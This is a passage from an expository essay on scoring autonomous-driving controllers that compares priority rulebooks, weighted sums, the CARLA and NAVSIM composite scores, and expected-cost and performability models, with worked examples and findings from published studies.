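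The safety score is itself an average, even when it is kept out of the overall average. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks, because a minor breach has a weight of 0.25 and 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A limit on $R_{\text{Saf}}$ would treat the two agents alike, so a limit meant to prevent catastrophes should apply to the number of severe breaches instead.

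### Rulebooks

A car that has to follow several rules must sometimes break one. Suppose it can avoid a cyclist only by crossing a solid line. If every rule is a hard limit, neither option is allowed and the car has no basis for choosing between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) proposes a priority order for such cases.

Each rule $r$ assigns a path $x$ a number $r(x)$ for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules together with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. A path $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

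$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

So a path may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. The car should cross the line to avoid hitting the cyclist, because the rule against hitting a cyclist is more important than the traffic rule against crossing the line.

Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks to compare individual paths, but testers can apply the same order to totals over 15 runs. They could rank collisions first, gridlock second, and clearance time and comfort last, without ranking those two against each other. B then beats A because it does better on collisions, which rank above every measure on which A does better.

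Suppose a controller D matches C on collisions and gridlock, but has a clearance time of 17 seconds to C's 20, and eight uncomfortable runs to C's five. The rulebook leaves C and D unranked. If a bus company later placed comfort above clearance time, C would rank higher. Adding a priority like this never reverses a comparison that the earlier order settled, so a regulator could set the highest priorities and leave the rest to operators.

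### When a profile gives no ranking

A buyer has to choose one controller, and a table of separate measures may not help much, especially if there are many of them. If the measures were unrelated and ties never happened, the chance that one of two controllers beats the other on every measure would be $2^{1-n}$ for $n$ measures. That is one in two for two measures, one in 16 for five, and one in 2,048 for twelve.

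Real measures tend to rise and fall together, which makes systems easier to compare on separate measures. In the Princeton tracker, the top agent dominates three of the other 14 agents on all twelve metrics, and eight on the four group scores. Grouping related metrics therefore settles many of the comparisons that the twelve metrics leave open. However, it requires some averaging within each group, and some of the score differences behind these comparisons are as small as 0.01.

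Many users of test results don't need a ranking. An engineer can tell what to work on next from seeing that B got stuck three times, but not from a score of 0.71. Mistakes are also easier to find in separate metrics than in a single published number. Four outside readers noticed that the preprint of the Princeton study gave an outcome consistency of zero to every task whose five runs did not all end the same way. Under the corrected formula, $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs, a task with four successes in five scores 0.36.

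The objection still applies to the buyer, though. A buyer who picks A or B from the table has weighed collisions against delay, perhaps without noticing, and nobody else can check how they weighed them.

### Where the limit comes from

A limit of one collision in 20 runs is arbitrary unless someone can justify choosing it over one in 10 or one in 1,000. Other industries do set such limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation, where the target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This example shows that a regulator can choose and enforce a limit, but not what the limit for cars should be. The record of competent human drivers is a more natural starting point, but testers would need results from humans driving the same staged scenarios.

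Critics can also object, correctly, that any limit above zero involves a trade-off, which the term "hard constraint" tends to obscure. Choosing a collision limit of one in 20 over one in 1,000 means accepting some collisions in return for faster or cheaper cars. But a limit requires this judgement once, in public, about the measure that matters most. A weighted score for five measures requires four exchange rates, including one between injuries and seconds, and people who could agree on a maximum collision rate may never agree on those.

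### Tiny differences and chance differences

More seriously, the lexicographic order lets even the smallest difference in safety outweigh any difference in performance. Suppose one controller has a single collision in 100,000 runs and crosses in 12 seconds, while another has no collisions and takes 59 seconds. Strict priority ranks the second higher. It would also rank a parked car above the first controller, because the parked car has no collisions. A minimum completion rate would exclude the parked car, but not necessarily the 59-second controller.

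Chance makes this worse. If two controllers both have a true collision probability of 5% per run and the runs are independent, their collision counts over 15 runs each will differ in about 63% of comparisons. In all of those, the lexicographic order ranks one controller above the other on safety and ignores clearance time, although the two are equally safe.

The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can lead in circles. Let a difference of one collision in 15 runs count as a tie, and take three controllers:

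| Controller | Collisions in 15 runs | Clearance time |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 30 s |
| Y | 1 | 20 s |
| Z | 2 | 10 s |

Y beats X because they tie on safety and Y is faster. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because a difference of two collisions exceeds the tolerance. Whichever controller the buyer picks, another one beats it.

A fixed limit avoids this, because testers compare every controller's collision rate with the same number. However, a tiny difference in collision rate can then decide whether a controller passes. Under a 5% limit, a controller with a collision rate of 4.9% passes even if it takes a minute to cross, and one with 5.1% fails even if it takes 12 seconds. This is more acceptable than circularity, as long as the testers publish the collision rates along with the verdict.

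## The case for one score built from weights and penalties

With a single score, the weights that a buyer would otherwise choose privately are in a published formula, where anyone can check and dispute them. The score also ranks every system tested, which competition organisers need. It gives engineers a quantity to maximise in training, which even Dash and colleagues needed for SpecGuard.

### A weighted sum

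The simplest single score gives each run a value between 0 and 1 on every measure, multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. For A and B, let a run earn 1 for avoiding a collision and 1 for containing no comfort violation. For time, it earns 12 seconds divided by its clearance time, or 0 if the car never cleared the intersection. The averages over 15 runs are then:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
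|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Time | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Comfort | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second, but the formula at least shows what each set implies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a run with a collision loses 0.5 for the collision and 0.3 for the crossing it never completed, while a run that takes 24 seconds instead of 12 loses 0.15. One collision lowers the score as much as about five slow crossings. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it lowers the score as much as 18. A reader who finds either ratio absurd can object to it, which is harder when a buyer weighs collisions against delays without writing the weights down.

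A weighted sum can give a parked car too high a score, because the car never collides and is perfectly comfortable. It scores 0.70 with the first weights and 0.90 with the second, level with B and ahead of A. Putting more weight on collisions would not move B ahead of the parked car, because neither has any.

### The CARLA driving score

Multiplying solves the problem of the parked car. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving programs in the CARLA simulator, scores each route as

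$$\text{driving score} = R \cdot P,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route the car completed and $P$ is a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A car that stays parked has $R = 0$ and scores nothing.

In CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the penalty is a product. Each type of infraction $j$ has a factor $p_j$, and the car's penalty is

$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

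where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of that type. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ (version 1.0) | Coefficient $c_j$ (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
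| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose a car completes 80% of a route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light. Version 1.0 gives it 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6 points, and version 2.1 gives it 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1.

These formulas also weigh some violations oddly against each other. In version 1.0, running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. In version 2.1, it takes three red lights to exceed the pedestrian penalty.

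The final score is the mean of the route scores, which can differ a lot from the product of the mean completion and the mean penalty. In one evaluation, described below, a program completed an average of 68.53% of each route, with an average penalty of 0.04. Multiplying these gives 2.7, but the program's driving score was 0.96, because it tended to get the worst penalties on the routes where it got furthest.

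### Why the product rewarded stopping early

A car that makes infractions at a steady rate collects more of them the further it drives. If the full route would bring the penalty down to $I$, then at a fraction $x$ of the route the penalty is $I^x$ and the score is

$$S(x) = 100\,x\,I^x, \qquad S'(x) = 100\,I^x(1 + x\ln I).$$

The slope is zero at $x^* = 1/\ln(1/I)$. This point comes before the end of the route when $I$ is below $1/e$, or about 0.37. For instance, a car with $I = 0.05$ scores 5 points if it drives the whole route, but 12.3 if it stops a third of the way through.

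*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold of 0.907 per kilometre, which agrees with the threshold of about 0.37 for a whole route. Its $I$ is a penalty per kilometre because the paper divides the number of infractions by the distance driven. On a route of $L$ kilometres the score is then $100\,x\,I^{Lx}$, and stopping early raises the score when $I$ is below $e^{-1/L}$. This threshold is 0.907 for the paper's route length of 10.295 km, and a penalty of 0.907 per kilometre compounds to about 0.37 over the whole route.

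Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that their own program, TransFuser++, had a penalty of 0.43 per kilometre, which puts the best stopping point at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. Because these were rough estimates, they made it stop after 1.5 km instead. They evaluated it with and without early stopping, three times each, on 20 long routes in a simulated town:

| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Mean penalty | Driving score |
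|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Includes the test town | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Excludes the test town | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Excludes the test town | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by 5.3 in one case and by 3.5 in the other, with no improvement in the driving.

Zimmerlin and colleagues also list five results from the competition's secret test routes, and none of the programs completed more than 18.1% of its routes. They infer that all good entries stopped early, deliberately or not. Cars that got stuck after a crash could also have low completion, so the results don't prove this for every entry. But the CARLA Leaderboard's organizers acknowledge that participants had worked out the trick and were looking for the best moment to stop, and they changed the penalty in March 2025 for this reason.

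### What the new penalty fixes

If $k$ is the sum of the coefficients for all the infractions on a full route, the score in version 2.1 at a fraction $x$ is

$$S(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + kx}, \qquad S'(x) = \frac{100}{(1 + kx)^2}.$$

The slope is always positive, so a car with a steady infraction rate gains by driving on, however badly it drives.

The fix penalizes repeated collisions lightly. For the score to keep rising, the penalty factor has to shrink more slowly than one over the distance driven, which is possible only if each further infraction lowers the score by less than the one before. On a completed route, the first pedestrian collision lowers the score by 50 points, the second by 17 and the third by 8. A car that hits ten pedestrians still scores 9.1, compared with 0.1 under the old product.

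Zimmerlin and colleagues instead propose multiplying completion by the penalty per kilometre rather than the accumulated penalty. This also makes the score rise linearly with distance, but a higher collision rate still lowers it sharply. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses this version for long routes, where the original score can fall as completion rises, and keeps the original for shorter ones.

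The argument for version 2.1 also assumes that danger is spread evenly along the route. If a car has driven 90% of a route without a violation and would hit a pedestrian in the last 10%, it scores 90 if it stops and 50 if it continues, though stopping is also the better driving in that case.

Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, used the new penalty to test TransFuser++ without early stopping. When they added a component that estimates collision risk, the driving score rose 14%, from 4.44 to 5.07, but collisions per kilometre fell only about 2%, from 1.65 to 1.61. Another version, trained from scratch, had fewer collisions per kilometre (1.58) and got further along its routes, but scored lower (4.88) because it had more infractions of other kinds. A developer who cares mainly about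 collisions would prefer this version despite its lower score, although the two versions' collision rates are so close that the difference may be due to chance.

A program can also get the highest average score while hardly moving in some scenarios. In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four programs in eight scenarios. LMDrive, which uses a language model, committed no infractions and had the highest driving score, about 68 if one averages its eight results, compared with 54.4 for the next best. But it covered only 2% of the route in two scenarios, including one in which a pedestrian crossed suddenly, and its average completion was the lowest of the four. Li and colleagues state the formula from version 2.1, although several of the penalties they report, such as 0.65 and 0.36, look like products of the old factors. This doesn't affect LMDrive's score, because it had no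 infractions.

### PDMS and EPDMS

NAVSIM, a test built from recordings of real traffic, combines a weighted sum with gates. The program proposes a path for the next four seconds and a simulator drives the car along it. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

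The gates are no at-fault collision ($NC$) and staying on the drivable area ($DAC$), and a zero on either sets the score to zero. The rest is a weighted average of time to collision ($TTC$), progress ($EP$) and comfort ($C$). $TTC$ drops from 1 to 0 if the car would hit something within a set time at its current speed and heading (*NAVSIM*, 2024). $EP$ compares the car's progress with that of a rule-based planner (*FlowR2A*, 2026).

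The collision gate has exceptions. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that hitting a static object carries a softer penalty, and that collisions that are not the car's fault don't count. Recorded traffic cannot react, so it may drive straight into a stopped car.

The extended version, EPDMS, adds gates for driving direction ($DDC$) and traffic lights ($TL$), and terms for lane keeping ($LK$) and extended comfort ($EC$):

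$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TL \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,C + 2\,EC}{16}.$$

Suppose a car passes every gate, stays in its lane, maintains a safe time to collision, makes 80% of the reference progress, and brakes hard enough to fail both comfort terms. Its PDMS is (5 + 4 + 0)/12 = 0.75 and its EPDMS is (4 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 0)/16 = 0.69. If it also runs a red light, its EPDMS falls to zero but its PDMS stays at 0.75, since PDMS has no term for traffic lights.

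The evaluator computes PDMS for each scene and then averages the scores (*ReactDrive*, 2026). *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averaged columns instead. If a car collides and leaves the road in one of two scenes and is perfect in the other, its average PDMS is 0.5. Both gates average 0.5, so applying the formula to those averages would give 0.25.

### Scores as training targets

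PDMS is named after a planner that uses the formula to choose among candidate paths, and developers now also train programs on the score. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained a program to propose 64 paths, predict the components of PDMS for each one, and drive the path with the best total. The program reached a PDMS of 90.0 when it learned the six components separately and 88.2 when it learned to predict only the final score. Keeping the components separate also let the researchers change the weights after training, which they used to make the driver safer but slower.

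This supports using a single score to choose between paths, but not to train a program to judge them. It is also a reason to choose the weights carefully, because a program trained on a score learns to favour what the score rewards. Kirby and colleagues added a training target that encouraged the car to get further in the same time. PDMS rose from 90.0 to 90.6, while EPDMS, on a harder set of scenes, fell from 39.4 to 37.8. The harder set had only seven scenes, so the fall is weak evidence, but Kirby and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the more cautious driving those scenes required.

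### Gates inside each run

A gate looks like a way to give safety priority. For A and B, let each run score

$$\text{no collision} \cdot (0.6 \cdot \text{time} + 0.4 \cdot \text{comfort}).$$

A has 12 perfect runs, one uncomfortable run scoring 0.6 and two collisions scoring 0, for an average of 0.84. B has six comfortable crossings scoring 0.7 each, six uncomfortable ones scoring 0.3 each and three gridlocked runs scoring 0.4 each, for an average of 0.48. A's lead is larger than under either weighted sum, despite its two collisions.

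The gate applies to each run separately, so good runs can still offset bad ones in the average. A collision lowers the total by at most the score of one perfect run. B would win here only if a run with a collision scored below −2.7 instead of 0.

NAVSIM results contain a similar case. In the comparison by Kirby and colleagues, PDM-Closed and AutoVLA both have a PDMS of 89.1. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner with exact information about its surroundings, while AutoVLA uses cameras. PDM-Closed loses 5.4 points out of 100 on at-fault collisions and AutoVLA only 1.6, but PDM-Closed makes up for this by staying on the road more reliably and making more progress (99.9 against 81.9).

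Testers could apply the gate to the whole test instead, so that one collision in any run sets the total to zero. A would then score 0 and B 0.48. But this makes a car more likely to score zero the more thoroughly it is tested. A car with a 1% chance of colliding in each run has a 14% chance of scoring zero in a test of 15 runs, and is almost certain to score zero in a test of 1,000.

### Do NAVSIM scores predict driving?

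NAVSIM takes little computing to run because each scene lasts four seconds and the traffic doesn't react. That is useful only if its scores help predict how a program drives over a whole route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM results with driving scores on Bench2Drive, whose 220 short routes have traffic that reacts to the car. Fifteen programs had relevant results, but only eight had all the figures needed for the comparison.

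They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the programs in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. These are the correlations with the Bench2Drive driving score:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation, 8 programs |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

PDMS does much better than an older kind of measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.36 for that distance over seven programs. The correlation is negative, as it should be if larger errors go with lower scores, but it is too weak to distinguish from chance.

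These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight programs. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision correlation of 0.45. SafeDrive has the best collision figure of the eight but ranks fifth on Bench2Drive, and removing it raises the collision correlation to about 0.67. The programs' collision figures all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, and this narrow range limits how well they can predict anything.

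Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalizes with factors of 0.70 for slowness and for timeouts. This may be partly right, but they also explain that the protocol they used moves the slowness penalty out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit, so slowness should have lowered SafeDrive's score less than they suggest. The choice of protocol can change scores a great deal. Hydra-NeXt, another of the programs, scores 73.86 under this protocol and 65.89 under the one that includes the slowness penalty.

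The Bench2Drive driving score is a product of completion and penalties, so progress unsurprisingly predicts it well. The high correlation for PDMS shows that the two composite scores produce mostly the same ranking, but not that either gives collisions the right weight.

### What sensitivity analysis can repair

Sensitivity analysis means changing the weights and checking whether the ranking changes. Under the weighted sum, A ranks above B whenever the collision weight is below 0.60, and B ranks above A whenever it is above 0.78. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between time and comfort. With the 3:2 split used above, the ranking flips at 0.73. Publishing this threshold is more useful than publishing either score, since readers can decide whether they would give collisions more or less weight.

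Counting how many combinations of weights favour each controller is less useful. Controller A wins with about 91% of all possible combinations, but 84% of all possible combinations give collisions a weight below 0.60, and hardly anyone would defend most of those.

The scale of each measure needs the same check as its weight. Dividing 12 seconds by the clearance time gives B's 24-second crossings a value of 0.5. A straight line from 1 at 12 seconds to 0 at the 60-second limit gives them 0.75, which moves the collision weight at which the ranking flips from 0.73 to 0.64. If testers gave collisions a weight of 0.70, the choice of scale would determine which system ranked first.

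Sometimes the weights hardly matter. Wang and colleagues replaced PDMS with the product of its two gates and progress, and then with the sum of progress and staying on the drivable area. Each reached the same correlation of 0.90. All eight programs score at least 99.9 for comfort and between 92.9 and 97.2 for time to collision, so these terms cannot change the order much, and their weights are not worth debating until programs differ more on them.

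Changing the weights cannot fix a formula that has the wrong form. With a collision gate inside each run, A scores higher than B whatever the weights for time and comfort. With CARLA's old product, milder factors would have moved the point at which stopping early raises the score, but the penalty would still fall below 1/e on a long enough route. Organisers would have found that flaw by asking how a participant could raise the score without driving better.

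### Adding a term for recovery

None of these scores has a term for recovery, although testers also want to measure recovery from danger. Adding a recovery term usually counts the same event twice, because a successful recovery already appears in the score as a run without a collision.

Two cars each meet a pedestrian at the intersection. The first slows early and crosses in 14 seconds with no violations flagged. The second notices the pedestrian too late, triggers the emergency brake and crosses in 19.2 seconds with a comfort violation. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first car scores 0.96 and the second 0.69, which is the right order. If testers add a bonus of 0.3 for a successful recovery, the second car rises to 0.99 and outranks the first because only the second needed to recover.

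Using the recovery success rate instead of a bonus has similar problems. A car that never needs to recover has no rate, so testers have to invent one. False alarms also inflate the rate, so a recovery term could reward at least 12 of the ghost-obstacle runs in the ninety-run study.

Failed recoveries also count more than once, even without a special term for recovery. Koran and colleagues call collisions "doubly detrimental" to the CARLA driving score because they lower the penalty factor and often leave the car stuck, which lowers completion too. If the car then fails to get through the scenario in time, version 2.1 adds another 0.4 to the sum in the penalty. Successful recoveries already raise the score. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a left turn in which TransFuser++ hit a vehicle but returned to its lane and finished the route, which gave it full completion.

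A recovery term makes more sense if the score penalizes flags instead of collisions. On a public road, testers hope to record no collisions, and flags may be most of their evidence. Each flag could subtract points, and a successful recovery could restore some of them. The recovery has to restore fewer points than the flag subtracted, or the car could raise its score by getting into danger.

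## The case for expected cost

Instead of scoring runs, testers can estimate a controller's expected cost to the car's occupants and other road users, which lets them credit a recovery without counting it twice. They assign each kind of event a probability and a cost. A recovery then lowers the estimate by preventing a collision, and a needless intervention raises it by wasting time. On this view, clearance times, flags and collisions are inputs to a model of the car in use.

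### Probability and severity

The simplest expected-cost model multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds the products. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, explains that if engineers express the damage in money, the total is in euros per year. A collision that costs €20,000 and happens once in ten years has a risk of €2,000 a year.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call this product misleading, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. They define risk as a list of triplets,

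$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\},$$

where $s_i$ is something that can happen, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst case downwards gives a curve, which shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. The sum of the products is the mean of that curve. Analysts can use the mean to compare designs, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that they lose a lot of information by doing so.

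They also argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes a risk only for its benefits. This is a reason to model clearance time and collisions together rather than judge safety first and speed afterwards.

### Working, degraded and failed

Many faults don't cause an accident but leave a system running badly. Meyer (1980) argued in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems* that engineers have to evaluate the performance and reliability of computing systems that degrade in this way together. He introduced a "capability function", which translates a system's behaviour into levels of service that matter to its users. A system's performability is the probability that it delivers a given level of service.

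The model also needs the coverage, which here means the probability that the system recovers from a fault. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced this parameter in 1969.

Suppose a robotaxi starts a ten-hour shift in full working order and develops faults at a rate of 0.01 per hour. With probability $c = 0.9$ it recovers into a degraded state and drives at half speed for the rest of the shift. Otherwise it stops for good. If we ignore second faults, the three states have these probabilities at the end of the shift:

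| State | Probability | Level of service |
|---|---|---|
| Working | $e^{-0.1} = 0.9048$ | 1 |
| Degraded | $0.9\,(1 - e^{-0.1}) = 0.0856$ | 0.5 |
| Failed | $0.1\,(1 - e^{-0.1}) = 0.0095$ | 0 |

On average the taxi works normally for $(1 - e^{-0.1})/0.01 = 9.516$ hours. The remaining 0.484 hours count as half in 90% of cases, so the taxi delivers the equivalent of 9.516 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.484 = 9.734 hours of full service.

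If coverage drops to 0.5, this average falls only slightly, to 9.64 hours. But the chance of delivering less than half a shift's worth of service, which happens only when the taxi stops for good within the first five hours, rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. An operator with a hospital contract would care much more about the second change. For this reason, Meyer says in *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability* that an evaluation generally requires the whole probability distribution of performance.

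Treating coverage as a single constant is also a simplification. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) models it for permanent, intermittent and transient errors, and includes events that interfere with a recovery. An autonomous car faces such interference if a second vehicle appears while it is braking for the first.

### The expected loss per crossing

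A single crossing can also end in one of three states. The car crosses undisturbed and loses no time, crosses after an intervention and loses $d$ seconds, or collides, which counts as $K$ seconds of delay.

Let $f$ be the chance that a crossing contains a hazard that would end in a collision without a recovery. If $c$ is the chance that the recovery prevents the collision, then the crossing ends in a collision with probability $f(1-c)$ and includes a useful intervention with probability $fc$. Let $a$ be the chance of a needless intervention. As long as a crossing contains at most one of these events, the expected loss is

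$$L = f(1-c)K + (fc + a)d.$$

In this formula, $c$ describes the monitor and the brake together. A danger the monitor misses lowers $c$ as much as one the brake fails to avert.

With $f$ = 0.1, $d$ = 10 seconds and $K$ = 10,000 seconds, the formula gives:

| Coverage $c$ | Needless interventions $a$ | Loss from collisions | Loss from interventions | Total $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 200 s | 2.8 s | 202.8 s |
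| 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 s | 2.9 s | 102.9 s |
| 0.8 | 0 | 200 s | 0.8 s | 200.8 s |

Raising coverage from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the loss. Eliminating all needless interventions saves two seconds, as much as raising coverage by 0.2 percentage points. Coverage $c$ is hard to estimate from tests, and testers who know only that it lies between 0.8 and 0.9 can't tell whether the loss is nearer 100 seconds or 200, however precisely they have measured the delays.

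The formula also gives a limit on how many false alarms are acceptable from a more sensitive monitor. Preventing a collision saves $K - d$ seconds and a needless stop loses $d$, so the monitor reduces expected cost if it adds fewer than 999 needless stops for each additional collision it prevents.

That figure is too high if needless stops are dangerous. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues point out in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022) that sudden unnecessary braking may surprise the vehicles behind. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused a collision, the expected cost of each would rise by 10 seconds, and the acceptable number would fall to about 500.

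$L$ is still a weighted sum, with $K$ as one of the weights, but $K$ has a unit. People can discuss whether they would wait three hours to avoid a particular collision, whereas a weight of 0.5 for collisions means little until someone works out what it implies.

### The cost of A and B

Controller A's 13 completed crossings took 12 seconds each. If each of its two collision runs costs 12 seconds plus $K$, its average cost is $12 + 2K/15$. Controller B's 12 crossings of 24 seconds and three gridlocked runs of 60 seconds average (288 + 180)/15 = 31.2 seconds. B therefore costs less if

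$$\frac{2K}{15} > 19.2, \quad \text{or} \quad K > 144 \text{ seconds}.$$

Almost everyone would rather be two and a half minutes late than have a collision, so they should prefer B. This choice does not require an exact value for a collision.

The break-even value of 144 seconds depends on how the testers count gridlock. A car that is stuck after 60 seconds still hasn't crossed, and someone may have to come and move it. If each gridlock really means a ten-minute delay, B's average rises to 139.2 seconds and the break-even value of a collision to 954 seconds, or about 16 minutes. Including comfort has a smaller effect. If people would accept a minute's delay to avoid an uncomfortable run, and gridlock is counted as before, the break-even value rises from 144 seconds to 234. B still looks better on any sensible valuation of a collision.

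Expected cost also avoids two awkward results of the other approaches. A parked car tied with B under one of the weighted sums, but its expected cost is at least 60 seconds per run, almost twice B's. And a controller that crosses in 12 seconds with one collision in 100,000 runs no longer automatically ranks below a collision-free controller that takes 59 seconds, but does so only if the cost of a collision exceeds 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days.

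### From test runs to ordinary crossings

Hazards that would end in a collision are rare in ordinary traffic, so $f$ is much lower than the 0.1 used above, and this can reverse an engineer's priorities. With $f$ = 0.0001 and the other values unchanged, raising coverage from 0.8 to 0.9 saves 0.1 seconds per crossing, while halving the needless interventions saves 1 second.

A model of use must also weight each scenario by how often it occurs. The overall collision rate of 8.9% in the ninety-run study weights all six scenarios equally. Suppose that 90% of real crossings are nominal, 6% are congested, 3% have conflicting traffic and 1% involve a pedestrian, with no attacks on the sensors. The rates that Srinivasan and colleagues measured would then give an overall collision rate of 0.87%.

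This estimate is fragile because it assumes a nominal collision rate of zero based on 15 runs. A true nominal rate of 1% would add 0.9 percentage points to the total, roughly doubling it. Testers tend to concentrate on difficult scenarios, but the estimated cost may depend mostly on the easy ones because there are so many of them.

### Four designs for a highway autopilot

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, applied a state model to a car that drives itself on highways without human supervision. The car is in a working state, a safe state (a controlled stop) or an unsafe state (a loss of control or other hazardous outcome). Component failures move it between states. The model includes no repairs, so every car eventually ends up either safe or unsafe. They compared four designs:

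| Design | How it guards against bad commands |
|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | Three channels each do the whole driving task, and voters follow the majority |
| Channel-wise checking | One monitor checks both the main system and a fallback that can stop the car |
| Layer-wise checking | The main system and the fallback each have their own monitor |
| AD-EYE | A monitor sets limits for the main system, but nothing checks the fallback |

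Complex components, such as planners and monitors, fail at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, and simple ones, such as voters, at $10^{-6}$. In the baseline, a failed complex component gives wrong output in 30% of cases and no output in the rest. Healthy channels in the triple-redundancy design can also disagree, at a rate of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$ per hour.

When no component can supply a reliable command, the car carries out a stored emergency stop. The stop succeeds with probability 0.85 in the baseline and 0.75 or 0.95 in the variants. This probability is a form of coverage, since it is the chance of a safe outcome once everything else has failed.

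For times up to 35,000 hours, Drago and colleagues calculated the probability that the car has avoided the unsafe state and the probability that it still works. Layer-wise checking was the safest overall, followed by channel-wise checking. Triple redundancy kept the car running longest when its channels seldom disagreed. When they disagreed often, it was the least safe and least reliable option because it needed the emergency stop so often.

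The designs rank differently by final outcome. AD-EYE was the most likely to end in the safe state, followed by channel-wise checking, while layer-wise checking did about as poorly as triple redundancy with little disagreement. Designs that stop at the first failure usually stop safely, while those that carry on are more useful in the meantime but have accumulated more failures by the time they end.

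Neither ranking is enough to choose a design. Drago and colleagues did not calculate costs, but an operator who replaces the car after each ending can divide the share of unsafe endings by the mean time to failure to get the rate of unsafe endings. A hypothetical design that ends unsafely in 15% of cases, after an average of 36,000 hours, has 4.2 unsafe endings per million hours. Another that ends unsafely in 25% of cases, after an average of 80,000 hours, has 3.1. The second design also has fewer safe stops per hour, so it costs less even though a larger share of its endings are unsafe.

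Changing the success rate of the emergency stop did not affect the mean time to failure, but it changed the share of safe endings, most of all for AD-EYE and channel-wise checking, which rely heavily on the stop. If every failure led to an emergency stop, raising its success rate from 0.75 to 0.95 would cut unsafe endings from 25% to 5%.

Another result shows the risk of using mean time to failure alone. AD-EYE's mean time to failure rose when more of the failed components gave wrong output instead of going silent. This is partly because nothing checks AD-EYE's fallback, so the car can keep driving with a broken fallback that nobody has noticed.

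The model assumes constant failure rates and leaves out ageing and delays in detecting faults. Its parameters are preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues did not check the results against real vehicles. They therefore present the differences between designs as indicative. The rankings are useful for comparing designs, but the probabilities are not enough to justify putting a car on the road.

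### The price of an injury

Ten thousand seconds, or less than three hours, may be reasonable for a scraped bumper, but it is far too low for an injury. If one collision in 1,000 kills someone who would have lived another 40 years, each death loses about 1.26 billion seconds, which adds 1.26 million seconds to $K$ even when only the lost time is counted. The average cost of a collision then depends almost entirely on the share that are fatal, and a test with a handful of collisions provides almost no information about that share.

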